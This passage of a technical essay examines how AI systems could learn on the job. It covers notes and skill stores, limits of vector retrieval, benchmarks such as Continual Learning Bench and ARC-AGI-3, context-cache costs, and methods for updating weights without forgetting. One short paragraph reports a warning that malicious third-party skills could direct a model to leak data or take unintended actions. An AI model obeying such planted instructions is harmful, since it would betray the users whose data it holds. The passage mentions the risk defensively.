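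The system also has advantages that people lack. A producer can open the notes, find the line about silences and correct it. If a week of bad feedback has spoiled the playbook, the firm can restore last week's copy. Zhang and colleagues add that a firm can delete particular items for legal or privacy reasons, which they call selective unlearning. A lesson spread over billions of weights is much harder to find and remove. However, deleting a note doesn't remove what the model learned about the subject before release.

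The comparison with a computer also shows the weakness of the argument. A processor carries out any valid program exactly, even an unfamiliar one, but a language model follows notes only as well as its training allows. Karpathy's coding models, for example, kept restoring a component that he had deliberately left out of his code. The argument therefore depends on how many useful behaviours a note can bring out of weights that were fixed before anyone wrote it.

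Kang and colleagues come closest to defending the claim, since they define learning around a frozen model as a form of continual learning. But they call it "complementary" to changing the weights and make no claim about AGI. Hou and colleagues do connect such learning with AGI, but they count changes to the weights as well. Lambert's argument that good context will be hard to tell from learning is similar, though it depends on models that reason well. None of them argues that retrieval alone would lead to AGI, which would be a strange claim because a store is only as useful as the model that reads it. The serious version of this view combines memory with scaling. Developers build a model that is good at reading and writing notes, and the notes supply what it needs to know for a particular job.

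### What a single vector cannot index

A lesson in the store is useless if the system can't find it. Vector search has a mathematical limit here, which Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, work out. Suppose that a store has n documents, that each query should return k of them, and that every possible set of k documents should be the right result for some query. Then:

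C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

C(n, k) is the number of such sets, d is the length of the vectors, and 2γ is the margin by which the right documents must outscore the others. The proof treats each query as a point on a sphere in d dimensions. Queries that return different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points can fit on the sphere with that spacing.

With γ at 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, vectors need only 6 numbers to retrieve any pair from a thousand documents, but at least 3,296 to retrieve any set of a thousand from a million documents. Large search engines mostly use vectors of fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the longest vectors in research have about 4,096.

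Few stores need to return every possible set, so Weller and colleagues built a more realistic test. It has 50,000 short descriptions of people and the things they like, and 1,000 questions, such as who likes a certain food, each with exactly two correct answers. The best vector models struggled to get even a fifth of the right people into their top hundred results. When the researchers reduced the store to the 46 people who were correct answers to at least one question, every model's top two results still included fewer than 60 per cent of the right people.

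The theorem can't explain this second failure. Weller and colleagues calculated vectors directly for the 46-person version and found that 12 numbers per person were enough, while the models had a thousand or more. The models evidently make poor use of the space they have. Later models may use it better, but training one of the tested models on similar questions barely helped.

Other search methods did much better on the same test. BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, was nearly perfect. But its score fell by more than 89 per cent when the researchers replaced words in the small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, read all 46 descriptions and 1,000 questions at once and answered every question correctly.

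The main reply is to let the model do the searching. An agent can search for "glasses", try "spectacles" if that fails, open the files that look promising and search again using what it has found. Agent Skills already works partly this way, because the model uses the descriptions to choose what to open. The Gemini result is encouraging, but it only shows that a model can pick out the right documents when it has few enough to read. At 200 tokens each, 50,000 descriptions would come to 10 million tokens, so an agent would have to narrow them down first. A bad first search could still miss the right ones. Agentic search would also take longer and cost more than a vector lookup, which RETRO could do in about 10 milliseconds.

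### Skills that resist written description

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for skills that people have but can't fully describe. If the producer's sense of how long a silence can last is one of these, no one can write it down as a rule in a note, so a better search engine won't help.

But a store can hold examples as well as rules. At a million tokens per hour of video, a 20-second clip takes about 5,600 tokens. If the producer corrects thirty silences during the contract, the clips from before and after each correction total about 330,000 tokens, which fits in a million-token context window. The model can then compare a new silence with all thirty and judge which it most resembles. People often learn taste in a similar way, from examples rather than definitions.

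Whether this works depends on what the weights can already do. If the model can't tell what makes one silence awkward and another moving, it won't find the pattern in thirty examples. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, noting that if no model can draw useful lessons from a task, the playbook won't contain any. The model also has to work out the taste from the examples again in every session, whereas a human editor learns to hear it without thinking. That may not matter to the producer, who cares only about the cut, unless the work becomes too slow or the model loses track of the examples among everything else in its context window.

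### Stale and cluttered stores

A store can be accurate when it is built and wrong two years later, like the 2016 copy of Wikipedia. Retrieving too much can also make a model perform worse. RETRO improved as it retrieved up to about 40 neighbours and then got worse, perhaps because the additional neighbours were less relevant.

ACE's counts of helpful and harmful uses should help with both problems, but they respond slowly to sudden change. If a rule about long silences helped 60 times before the interview show switched to short clips and has done harm 5 times since, it still has an excellent record. Old test cases can hinder adaptation even more. With B at zero, the system that Kang and colleagues describe would reject a change that suited the new clips if it spoiled the long episodes that the firm no longer makes. Someone has to tell the system which old behaviour is still worth protecting,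 or the system has to infer this from the producer's comments.

A more serious problem is that a model may write down something false. Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on labelling terms in financial documents, letting it update its playbook as it worked but giving it no correct answers. Its accuracy was 67.3 per cent, compared with 70.7 per cent for the model without notes. ACE did improve without correct answers in AppWorld, where it could see whether its programs ran or failed. Learning in the weights also depends on good feedback, but a written mistake is easier to find if someone reads the notes.

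Another risk is that skills from other people may be malicious. Anthropic warns that such a skill could direct Claude to leak data or take other unintended actions, and advises users to audit any skill from a source they don't fully trust. Auditing is practical for a firm with a dozen skills, but much less so for an agent that chooses from a million.

### The video editor's notebook

For the interview show, most of the problems with search wouldn't arise, because the producer's comments would all fit in the context window. The editor would need search mainly for the footage, for example to find every earlier moment when a guest had told the same story. Transcripts would make that easier, and the editor could open the video when they weren't enough.

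The harness would keep a playbook of the producer's preferences, a skill with a program that formats the captions, and a folder of corrected silences. When the show switched to clips, the producer could mark the old rules as applying only to long episodes, and the editor could follow the new ones that day. But like an editor with only shallow continual learning, it would still make poor clips if its original training had not covered clip-making.

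## How well frozen models learn on the job

A frozen model that does its fortieth assignment well might have done it just as well at the start. The best way to find out whether its notes helped is to run the same system with and without them. Several benchmarks from 2026 test AI agents on long series of related jobs, but not all include this comparison.

### Five assignments in the same job

More than 50 professionals wrote the 120 tasks in *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026), which cover 89 occupational roles. Each task has five levels, each a new assignment in the same job. In one task, the agent works for a team whose chip uses an old version of an open-source processor design. It first works out what an upgrade would involve and which later bug fixes affect the chip. It then measures the errors in a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old version, and checks the result for security.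 At the fifth level, it writes a notice about chips the company has already sold and must rerun tests from the second and fourth levels to do so.

An AI grader checks each submission against a list of requirements, about 19 at the first level and 37 at the fifth, and passes it only if it meets all of them. An agent that fails a level can't go on to the next, and the levels it doesn't reach also count as failures. The model's weights stay fixed, but the harness keeps notes and skills from one task to the next.

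The CLE Team ran 17 combinations of model and harness through all 120 tasks twice. In the first trial, the agent could submit once per level. In the second, an agent that failed was told which category of requirement it had missed and could revise its work once. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2 per cent of levels in the first trial and 47.7 per cent in the second, in which it finished 28 of the 120 tasks (23.3 per cent). Feedback and revision together added a median of 5.3 percentage points.

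A score of 47.7 per cent sounds as if the system failed half the work it attempted, but the rule about unreached levels lowers it. If an agent passes each level it attempts with probability p, the share of all levels it passes is:

(p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵) / 5

If p, the chance of passing each level the agent reaches, is 0.76, the agent passes 47 per cent of all levels and finishes 25 per cent of tasks, which is close to the actual result. Opus 5 therefore passed roughly three in four of the levels it reached, on a test where missing one requirement counts as a failure.

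None of the 17 systems ran with its memory switched off, so the score mixes what the model could already do with what it learned along the way. The CLE Team acknowledges that measuring how much the notes helped would take a matched run in which the harness returned to its initial state before each task. Even that run would miss some of what carries over within a task, because the agent's files and application records stay in place from level to level. In 88 of the 120 tasks, the instructions or the grading list refer to files from an earlier level, which an agent with no memory could still open.

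Comparing the two trials doesn't solve the problem, because the second adds both feedback and another attempt, and an agent may do better on a second attempt without keeping anything for later. One system, OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed fewer levels with the extra attempt (10.0 per cent) than without it (11.3 per cent), so differences of a percentage point or two between runs may mean little.

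An agent that learns nothing can still have a pass rate that rises from level to level, because the hard tasks drop out. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90 per cent chance of passing each level, and half are hard, with a 30 per cent chance. The agent passes 60 per cent of first levels, then 75 per cent of the second levels it reaches and 84 per cent of the third. In the second trial, the median system passed the second level on 55 per cent of the tasks where it had passed the first, and the fifth level on 80 per cent of the tasks where it had passed the fourth. This rise looks like learning but could have the same cause, and the CLE Team gives the same warning about its own figures.

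The choice of harness mattered more than feedback. With the same six models, Hermes-Agent passed an average of 28.2 per cent of levels in the second trial, while OpenClaw passed 16.8 per cent. Changes outside the weights can therefore greatly affect performance. But better memory may explain only part of Hermes-Agent's lead, because a harness also controls the model's tools and how long it works, and Hermes-Agent used 1.9 times as many tokens.

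### The same system with and without its past

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests systems with and without memory. Each of its six tasks consists of tens of related problems. A system works through the series with its history available, then does the same problems again as if each were its first. The gain is the reward with history minus the reward without it. Since the same model attempts the same problems both times, its existing ability and the problems' difficulty cancel out.

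In one task, the system answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with deliberately obscure labels. A column called "vrf" records whether a purchase was verified, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The system can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of those queries it doesn't use. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

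To compare different kinds of task, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (reward with history − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

Suppose a system needs 12 queries per question without its history and 9 with it. Its rewards are 0.2 and 0.4. If the maximum is 1, its normalised gain is 0.2 / 0.8, or 25 per cent. That is about what the best system achieved across the six tasks. Some of the results were:

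| What the system keeps | Model | Normalised gain, with 95% interval | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code's session, compacted as it grows | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Notepad the model writes itself | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves ten at a time | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
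| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| ACE playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notepad the model writes itself | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

These gains are direct evidence that systems with frozen weights can learn from their own work. They are modest, but even a perfect learner would probably fall short of 100 per cent, because it would have to explore before it had anything to reuse.

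Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems, but their results support a narrower claim. Full history did better than ACE, and better than the notepad with both models in the table, but Mem0 matched it. With a third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad gained 9.4 per cent and full history 6.2 per cent, though the intervals overlap. Full history also benefited from the short length of the job, since tens of problems usually fit in a context window. It would lose that advantage in a longer job, where the history no longer fits and a memory system is most useful.

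The size of the gain depended heavily on the task. The best system learned clearly in a simulated radio-monitoring task, where it had to list every transmitter in a band, including silent ones, and could do so by remembering which ones it had detected in earlier scans. It gained almost nothing in a task on disease outbreaks, where it had to work out patterns that held across studies with different confounding factors. Experts had confirmed that the patterns were learnable, but every system seemed to be misled by chance correlations, and notes can't preserve an inference that the model failed to make. The best system also gained little in a coding task, even though remembering how the code was organised should have helped.

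Changes to the task caused further difficulty. Asawa and colleagues measured the gain on the first problem after a change, when a system has only older lessons to rely on, separately from the gain on later problems, when it has had feedback on the new conditions. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no gain on the first problem, so they were learning each version of the task largely from scratch. Systems also kept acting on early mistakes even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. An editor with this weakness might keep following a mistaken idea about the producer's taste after several corrections.

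The models in this test date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better. The low scores also don't show that continual learning in the narrow sense would do better, because Asawa and colleagues tested no system that changed its weights.

### When earlier work has something to teach

A model may gain little from its memory because the memory works badly, or because the earlier tasks contained little that was useful later. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by comparing ordinary series of tasks with series built so that parts of earlier solutions, evidence or working methods are useful later. The tasks cover coding, research and reasoning about language.

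Memory designs differed little in performance on the ordinary series, but the controlled series showed more clearly which ones helped a system learn new lessons. Gains on ordinary series and on tasks held back for testing were often small, and memory sometimes made performance worse. Shu and colleagues conclude that agents need memories that balance learning new things with reliably reusing old ones. Another benchmark, *ContinualSkillBench*, gives agents 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields. Agents generally did better when they worked through the subtasks in order, but the improvement varied widely with the model and the field.

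These results suggest that memory will help more in repetitive jobs. The interview show resembles a controlled series, since the same producer comments on the same kind of footage every week. A consultant who moves from a hospital to a shipping company can reuse less, and more of the old notes could mislead.

Hu, Long and Wang (2026) explain one way memory can do harm. Because the context window is limited, old and new experiences compete for retrieval. Suppose the harness retrieves ten notes at a time, and the editor has 200 old notes on long interviews and 5 new ones on short clips. Even if the clip notes are the right ones, the interview notes may fill most of the ten places because so many of them look relevant. Kang and colleagues found a trade-off between old and new abilities when a harness saves changes, and this example shows that it also arises when the harness retrieves notes.

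Memory can also help at one stage of a job and make no difference at another. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives agents a series of machine-learning research problems and measures separately how past work affects their starting point, their experiments and their final solution. An agent that remembers a good first attempt may save time but reach the same answer as one that remembers nothing, which would lower a firm's bill without improving the work.

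### Learning an unfamiliar game

The best evidence for fast learning by a frozen model comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the agent gets no verbal instructions and has to explore, infer the goal, work out how the game behaves and plan its moves. Broad knowledge helps less here than in an exam because the agent has to discover the rules while it plays.

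ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9 per cent with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, at a cost of $19,000. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also uses OpenAI's own software to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

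The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the 37-point difference came from s, the state outside the weights. With the standard harness, the model had to reconstruct its understanding of the game from its notes, which might include a rule but omit the guesses it had already rejected. Patel makes a similar complaint about Claude Code's summaries. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that, where both harnesses succeeded, the adapter, which retains the reasoning, used 49 per cent fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

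OpenAI had seen a similar effect with an older model. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), no leading model had got past the first level of one game with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its harness retained its reasoning and compacted the conversation. Neither comparison shows how much each of the two settings contributed.

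The standard harness is still the fairer basis for comparing models. TNW notes that people widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. The adapter score is a better measure of how well a frozen model can learn when it keeps its earlier reasoning.

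By that measure, Astra learns these games well. ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. This counts against the general claim that models need far more experience than people do, at least for learning within a session. Astra worked partly by turning each game into a compact set of logical rules, written in a shorthand it invented. This method suits games that follow exact rules, but it would be less help in learning the producer's taste in silences.

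Success within a session also doesn't show that a system can learn over months. A game is short enough for compaction to preserve what matters, and the agent can see the result of an action at once. It needs its lessons only until the game ends. In a six-month job, unrelated work comes between a lesson and its next use, and some lessons stop being true. A test closer to those conditions would have Astra learn a game, play a hundred others, and then return to the first with one rule changed.

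Repeated compaction is a particular risk. If a harness compacted its history once a day and kept a random 99 per cent of the useful details each time, only 27 per cent of the first day's details would remain after 130 working days. A good harness would protect the important details, but it would have to identify them. According to AGI Society, ARC Prize cautions against taking a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

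### The memory cost of six months

A system that could keep its whole history would not need compaction. The main obstacle is the cost of a long context. As a language model reads, it stores two lists of numbers for each token in each of its layers. One, the key, helps later tokens judge whether the earlier one is relevant, and the other, the value, holds the information they take from it. The model keeps these lists in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. The size of the cache is:

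bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. A head is one of several parallel sets of such lists within a layer, and the head size is the length of each list. In Meta's published configuration, Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, and each number usually takes two bytes. The result is 327,680 bytes, the 320 kilobytes per token in Patel's calculation. Meta didn't design this model for very long windows, but its configuration gives an idea of what they would cost:

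| Contents of the context | Tokens | Cache |
|---|---|---|
| The producer's comments over 26 weeks | 35,000 | 11 gigabytes |
| Thirty corrected silences, before and after | 330,000 | 108 gigabytes |
| Six months of reading, eight hours a day | 21 million | 6.9 terabytes |
| The interview show's raw footage | 260 million | 85 terabytes |

The model's weights take up 140 gigabytes, and the cache for six months of reading would be 49 times as large. Customers can share the weights, but each needs a separate cache. Storing the cache on disk overnight is easier than using it. With ordinary attention, the process by which a model draws on earlier tokens, the model has to read the whole cache for every token it writes, so a 500-token answer would require moving about 3.4 petabytes of data.

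The total amount of reading also grows faster than the number of assignments. If each assignment adds one unit to the history and the model reads the whole history each time, 40 assignments require 820 units of reading (1 + 2 + … + 40). With 400 assignments, the total is 80,200 units, about 98 times as much. Keeping the full history was cheaper than ACE in Continual Learning Bench, but that result may not hold for a job with hundreds of assignments.

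### Cheaper attention and its limits

Developers can reduce the memory required in several ways. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, compresses the keys and values in each of its 61 layers into 576 numbers per token. At two bytes each, that comes to about 70 kilobytes per token, so six months of reading would take 1.5 terabytes instead of 6.9. In Google's Gemma 3, five out of every six layers attend only to the last 1,024 tokens, which cuts the cache for a very long text to about a sixth of its full size. Information from further back has to pass through the remaining layers.

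DeepSeek-V3.2 uses sparse attention. A small component that takes little compute scores the earlier tokens, and the main model then reads only the 2,048 that score highest. This greatly reduces how many tokens the main model reads but doesn't shrink the cache. In a context of 21 million tokens, the model would read about one in 10,000 at each step, so it would in effect be retrieving from its own context. Like any search, the selection could miss something important.

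A longer context can also make a model less accurate, because irrelevant tokens compete with relevant ones. Attention turns each earlier token's score into a share of the total by the same rule that RAG uses to weight its passages. If one relevant token scores s points more than each of n irrelevant ones, its share is:

e^s / (e^s + n)

If the relevant token scores 10 points higher than each irrelevant token, it gets 96 per cent of the attention among a thousand irrelevant tokens, 2 per cent among a million and 0.1 per cent among 21 million. To get half the attention among 21 million, it would need a lead of about 17 points. A model therefore needs to discriminate more sharply as its context grows. This calculation doesn't set a limit on accuracy, because models have many heads and layers, and training on long inputs can teach them to produce larger leads. Sparse attention can also help.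 If the relevant token is among the 2,048 that the model reads, a 10-point lead gives it 91 per cent of the attention.

Asawa and colleagues found that systems with their full history in context gave too much weight to recent problems and too little to older ones that were still relevant, even though each series had only tens of problems. A context window that holds six months of work would therefore be of limited use unless the model also learned to use the older parts of it.

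The most valuable material for the interview show is small. All the producer's comments and the thirty corrected silences would together take up about 120 gigabytes with Llama's design and 26 gigabytes with DeepSeek-V3's.

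## Whether weights can be updated in use without damage

A small set of add-on weights needs about as much memory as a short iPhone video, according to Transformer. That is far less than the cache needs for the producer's comments and corrected silences. Weights are therefore a much more compact place to store what a model learns in use, provided that training can add it without damaging older abilities. Most remedies for forgetting either reuse some of the old data or restrict what training on new data can change.

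### Replaying old data

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, and the training program minimises the two losses together:

total loss = loss on new data + loss on replayed data

In the two-weight model from earlier, task A maps (1, 1) to 2 and task B maps (1, 0) to 0. Training on task B alone moved the weights from (1, 1) to (0, 1), which changed the model's answer on task A from 2 to 1. If the program also replays task A's one example, the total squared error is (w1 + w2 − 2)² + w1², which is zero only at (0, 2), where both answers are right.

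A language model has too many old abilities to replay all the data behind them. Van de Ven and colleagues think a small sample can be enough, because keeping an ability usually takes less training than learning it. Replaying only old items that resemble the new ones may even be enough, since unrelated items interfere with each other less. The survey by Hou and colleagues cites encouraging evidence from Ibrahim and colleagues, who continued the pretraining of models with 405 million and 10 billion weights on new text. They mixed in a little of the original text and temporarily raised the step size again, and performance on the original text hardly fell.

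A developer can do this because it still has the original text. A firm that downloads an open model usually doesn't have that text, though it could ask the model to generate substitutes. Van de Ven and colleagues warn that generated replay is only as good as the generator. Karpathy's complaint that models' outputs are too alike would also apply here.

### Penalising changes to important weights

Without old data, a training program can still discourage changes to the weights that mattered most for old tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced the best-known method, elastic weight consolidation, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). They compare it to a spring that pulls the weights back towards their old values. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) gives the loss as:

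ℓ(θ) = ℓ_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ)²

Here ℓ_new is the loss on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θ̂ᵢ is its value after training on the old task, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ sets how strongly the penalty holds weight i near its old value. It comes from the Fisher information, which estimates how much a small change in the weight would affect the model's predictions on the old data.

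In the two-weight model, both of task A's inputs are 1, so both weights matter equally and both springs have a stiffness of 1. If the loss for task B is half the squared error, the total is:

½w1² + (λ/2) [(w1 − 1)² + (w2 − 1)²]

Nothing moves w2 away from 1, and w1 settles at λ/(1 + λ). When λ is 1, the weights are (0.5, 1), so the model outputs 1.5 on task A instead of 2, and 0.5 on task B instead of 0. Changing λ only shifts error from one task to the other, because the two errors always add up to 1.

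The penalty misses (0, 2) because it treats the weights as independent. Task A only needs them to add up to 2, so w1 could fall safely if w2 rose by the same amount. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out the full version of the penalty, which also has a number for each pair of weights. For the two-weight model, this is (λ/2)(w1 + w2 − 2)², the same as replaying task A, and training reaches (0, 2). But a model with 8 billion weights has about 32 billion billion pairs, so researchers mostly use the independent version or another approximation.

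Van de Ven and colleagues point out that it is very hard to tell how important a weight is, because a network's behaviour depends on its weights in complicated ways. They suggest it may be more effective to constrain the behaviour directly, by penalising changes in the network's answers to a chosen set of inputs.

### Add-on weights and memory slots

LoRA leaves the original weights alone. Where the model has a table of weights W, LoRA adds the product of two much thinner tables:

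W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With 32 columns in B and 32 rows in A, those two tables hold 262,144 numbers in total, 1.6 per cent as many. Training changes only B and A, and the developer can remove them to get the original model back exactly.

But the add-on affects every input while it is in use. If the AI editor learned to make clips this way and its trailers got worse, the firm would have to know when to switch the add-on off. A small add-on can also hold only a limited amount. Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work well for amending recipes but would be a very awkward way to turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

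Sparse memory fine-tuning is meant to limit each change to the inputs it concerns. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes a model that has a large set of trainable memory slots but uses only a few at a time, and training changes only the slots in use. If a layer had a million slots and each token used 32, training on one token would change about 0.003 per cent of them, and inputs that used other slots would be unaffected. The method should suit separate facts better than a skill that affects everything the model does, because a general improvement in an editor's timing, for example, would require changes to a great many slots.

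### Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers that someone else supplies, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting, even when both methods do equally well on the new task.

The researchers trained the 3-billion-weight language model Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-weight robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings using reinforcement learning and dozens more using supervised fine-tuning, then compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. With reinforcement learning, scores on unrelated tests stayed nearly level as the model improved at the new task. With supervised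 fine-tuning, the model lost old abilities as it improved, most sharply in mathematics.

Their explanation starts from the fact that many tasks have more than one right answer. Suppose the AI editor would end a scene quickly with probability 0.4, slowly with probability 0.1, and badly the rest of the time, and that the producer would accept either a quick or a slow ending. Rewarding both removes the bad endings but keeps the balance between the good ones, so the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2. Supervised training on an example that happens to have a slow ending pushes the probability of a slow ending towards 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new probabilities q have moved from the old ones p:

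D(q‖p) = Σ q ln(q/p)

It is 0.69 for the rewarded editor and 2.30 for the editor that always chooses a slow ending. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the successful outputs, in their original proportions, is the smallest change that makes the model succeed every time. They also prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges on the nearest solution the model can represent.

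In a small network that sorted pictures of digits into odd and even, a KL measure comparing the models from old to new accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. The opposite order, used above, accounted for 93 per cent. In the language models, the KL measure accounted for 71 per cent. Changes in the weights themselves were a much poorer guide, accounting for 34 to 58 per cent in the small network. In the two-weight model, for example, (0, 1) is closer than (0, 2) to the starting weights but is the solution that forgets. The KL measure could be useful to developers because it requires only examples of the new task.

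Two further experiments suggest that reinforcement learning limits forgetting by keeping the model close to its old behaviour. In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels required the smallest shift in behaviour. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry questions, reinforcement learning protected old abilities as well when it ignored failed attempts as when it penalised them. A method that penalised wrong answers but did not train on the model's own outputs caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised training.

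*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence. The correlation across its models, methods and datasets was 0.52, which accounts for about 27 per cent of the variation, and a larger shift did not always mean more forgetting. The evidence that training on the model's own outputs reduces forgetting is therefore stronger than the evidence that KL divergence predicts it. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger shift disrupts old knowledge, or whether the link holds in the largest models.

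### Self-distillation

If the AI editor never leaves a silence of the length the producer likes, reinforcement learning has no successful attempt to reward. Self-distillation avoids this problem by using the same model as both teacher and student. In the original version, which *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* calls SDFT, the teacher has a demonstration in its context window and the student doesn't. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student learns to act as if it had seen the demonstration. Because they share a model, the teacher's answers tend to be close to what the student would have produced.

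For the interview show, the teacher could have one of the producer's corrected silences in context when editing a similar scene, and the student would learn to make the same edit without it. Over time, this could move what the model learned in context into its weights. But the method depends on in-context learning, so if the teacher can't infer why the producer preferred the corrected version, the student would learn nothing useful from it.

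### Fast and slow weights

Other researchers let different parts of a network learn at different speeds. Van de Ven and colleagues describe designs in which each connection has a fast weight that follows recent data and a slow weight that gradually catches up. For example, the slow weight might close 1 per cent of the gap at each step. If the fast weight jumps to a new value and returns after five steps, the slow weight moves only 5 per cent of the way to that value, compared with 95 per cent if the fast weight stays there for 300 steps. The producer's brief changes of preference would therefore have little effect on the slow weight, but a permanent switch to short clips would eventually change it.

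Google has tried related ideas in language models. Titans, first published in December 2024, pairs a large frozen model with a small memory network that updates its weights in real time when it encounters something surprising. Nested Learning, published in November 2025, arranges a network's layers in a hierarchy from fast to slow. Google used it to build HOPE, which did better on several benchmarks than standard transformers, the design behind today's language models, according to the publication Transformer.

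HOPE's two versions have 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than the trillion that Transformer estimates for Gemini 3 Pro. The roboticist Chris Paxton said it seemed "far from use on anything more than toy tasks". Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was not new and that the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Google tested how well HOPE kept old memories, but not whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Ali Behrouz, the Nested Learning paper's lead author, also doubted that his results were enough to achieve continual learning.

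Liu objects more broadly that people still have to give the model neatly packaged data and work out which of its parts to update, and when. This is also true of most of the methods above; Shenfeld and colleagues, for example, chose each new task and supplied its reward. But an AI editor would have to work out for itself which of the producer's remarks were lessons and which were jokes. Liu also warns that a model with several learning systems is hard to control, because it is difficult to tell which system caused a mistake.

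### Eight methods on the same model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight ways of updating a system, including some that leave the weights unchanged. The main experiments all start from Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model with 8 billion weights, with its reasoning mode turned off.

| Method | What it changes | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | The model's written instructions | Learned fast, then lost its gains |
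| ACE | A playbook of notes | Similar to GEPA, but less extreme |
| SFT | All the weights, using supplied answers | Stayed near chance on company reports |
| SDFT | All the weights, held close to the model's previous version | Kept its gains across subjects |
| GRPO | All the weights, by reinforcement learning | Best at updating facts without harming others |
| SDPO | All the weights, by favouring the model's better answers over its worse ones | Kept most of its gains across subjects |
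| Cartridges | A trainable cache that a frozen model reads | Stable, but learned few new tasks |
| In-place TTT | Some weights, temporarily, for each input | Changed little |

This comparison uses a modified version of SDFT. The teacher at each stage is the model from the end of the previous stage, so training on new material also pulls the student back towards its earlier behaviour.

The researchers measured two kinds of transfer between stages. If there are K stages and R(i, j) is the accuracy on stage j after training up to stage i, backward and forward transfer are:

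BWT = [1/(K − 1)] Σ [R(K, k) − R(k, k)], for k = 1 to K − 1

FWT = [1/(K − 1)] Σ [R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k)], for k = 2 to K

Backward transfer (BWT) compares the final score on each earlier stage with the score just after training on it, and is negative if the system forgot. Forward transfer (FWT) measures whether earlier training helped with a stage before the system trained on it. Suppose an editor trains on interviews, then trailers, then clips. Its score on interviews falls from 70 after the first stage to 60 at the end, and its score on trailers falls from 65 after the second stage to 61 at the end. Its backward transfer is the average of −10 and −4, or −7. If training on interviews raised its score on trailers from 40 to 46, and the first two stages raised its score on clips from 30 to 32, its forward transfer is the average of 6 and 2, or 4.

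A system that learns nothing has a backward transfer of zero, which is better than this editor's −7. Neither formula measures how well the system learns the last stage. The accuracy scores are therefore a better guide than the transfer figures alone.

In the experiment on unrelated subjects, the model trained on 500 examples of tool use, then 500 questions about company finances, then 500 about biology. GEPA's finance score rose by almost 40 per cent during the second stage but lost nearly all of that gain during the third. ACE followed much the same pattern but was slightly more stable. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above their starting points. SDPO also finished above its starting points in finance and biology, and both SDFT and SDPO kept tool use at around 55 to 60 per cent.

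Some of the forgetting may have been of answer formats, since each subject had its own and a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero. GEPA also had to carry a single set of instructions from one subject to the next. A firm could avoid much of this forgetting by keeping separate instructions for each subject, as Agent Skills already allows. The tool-use test had only 50 questions, so a score of 57 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points, and small differences between methods could be due to chance.

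### Updating facts and predicting share prices

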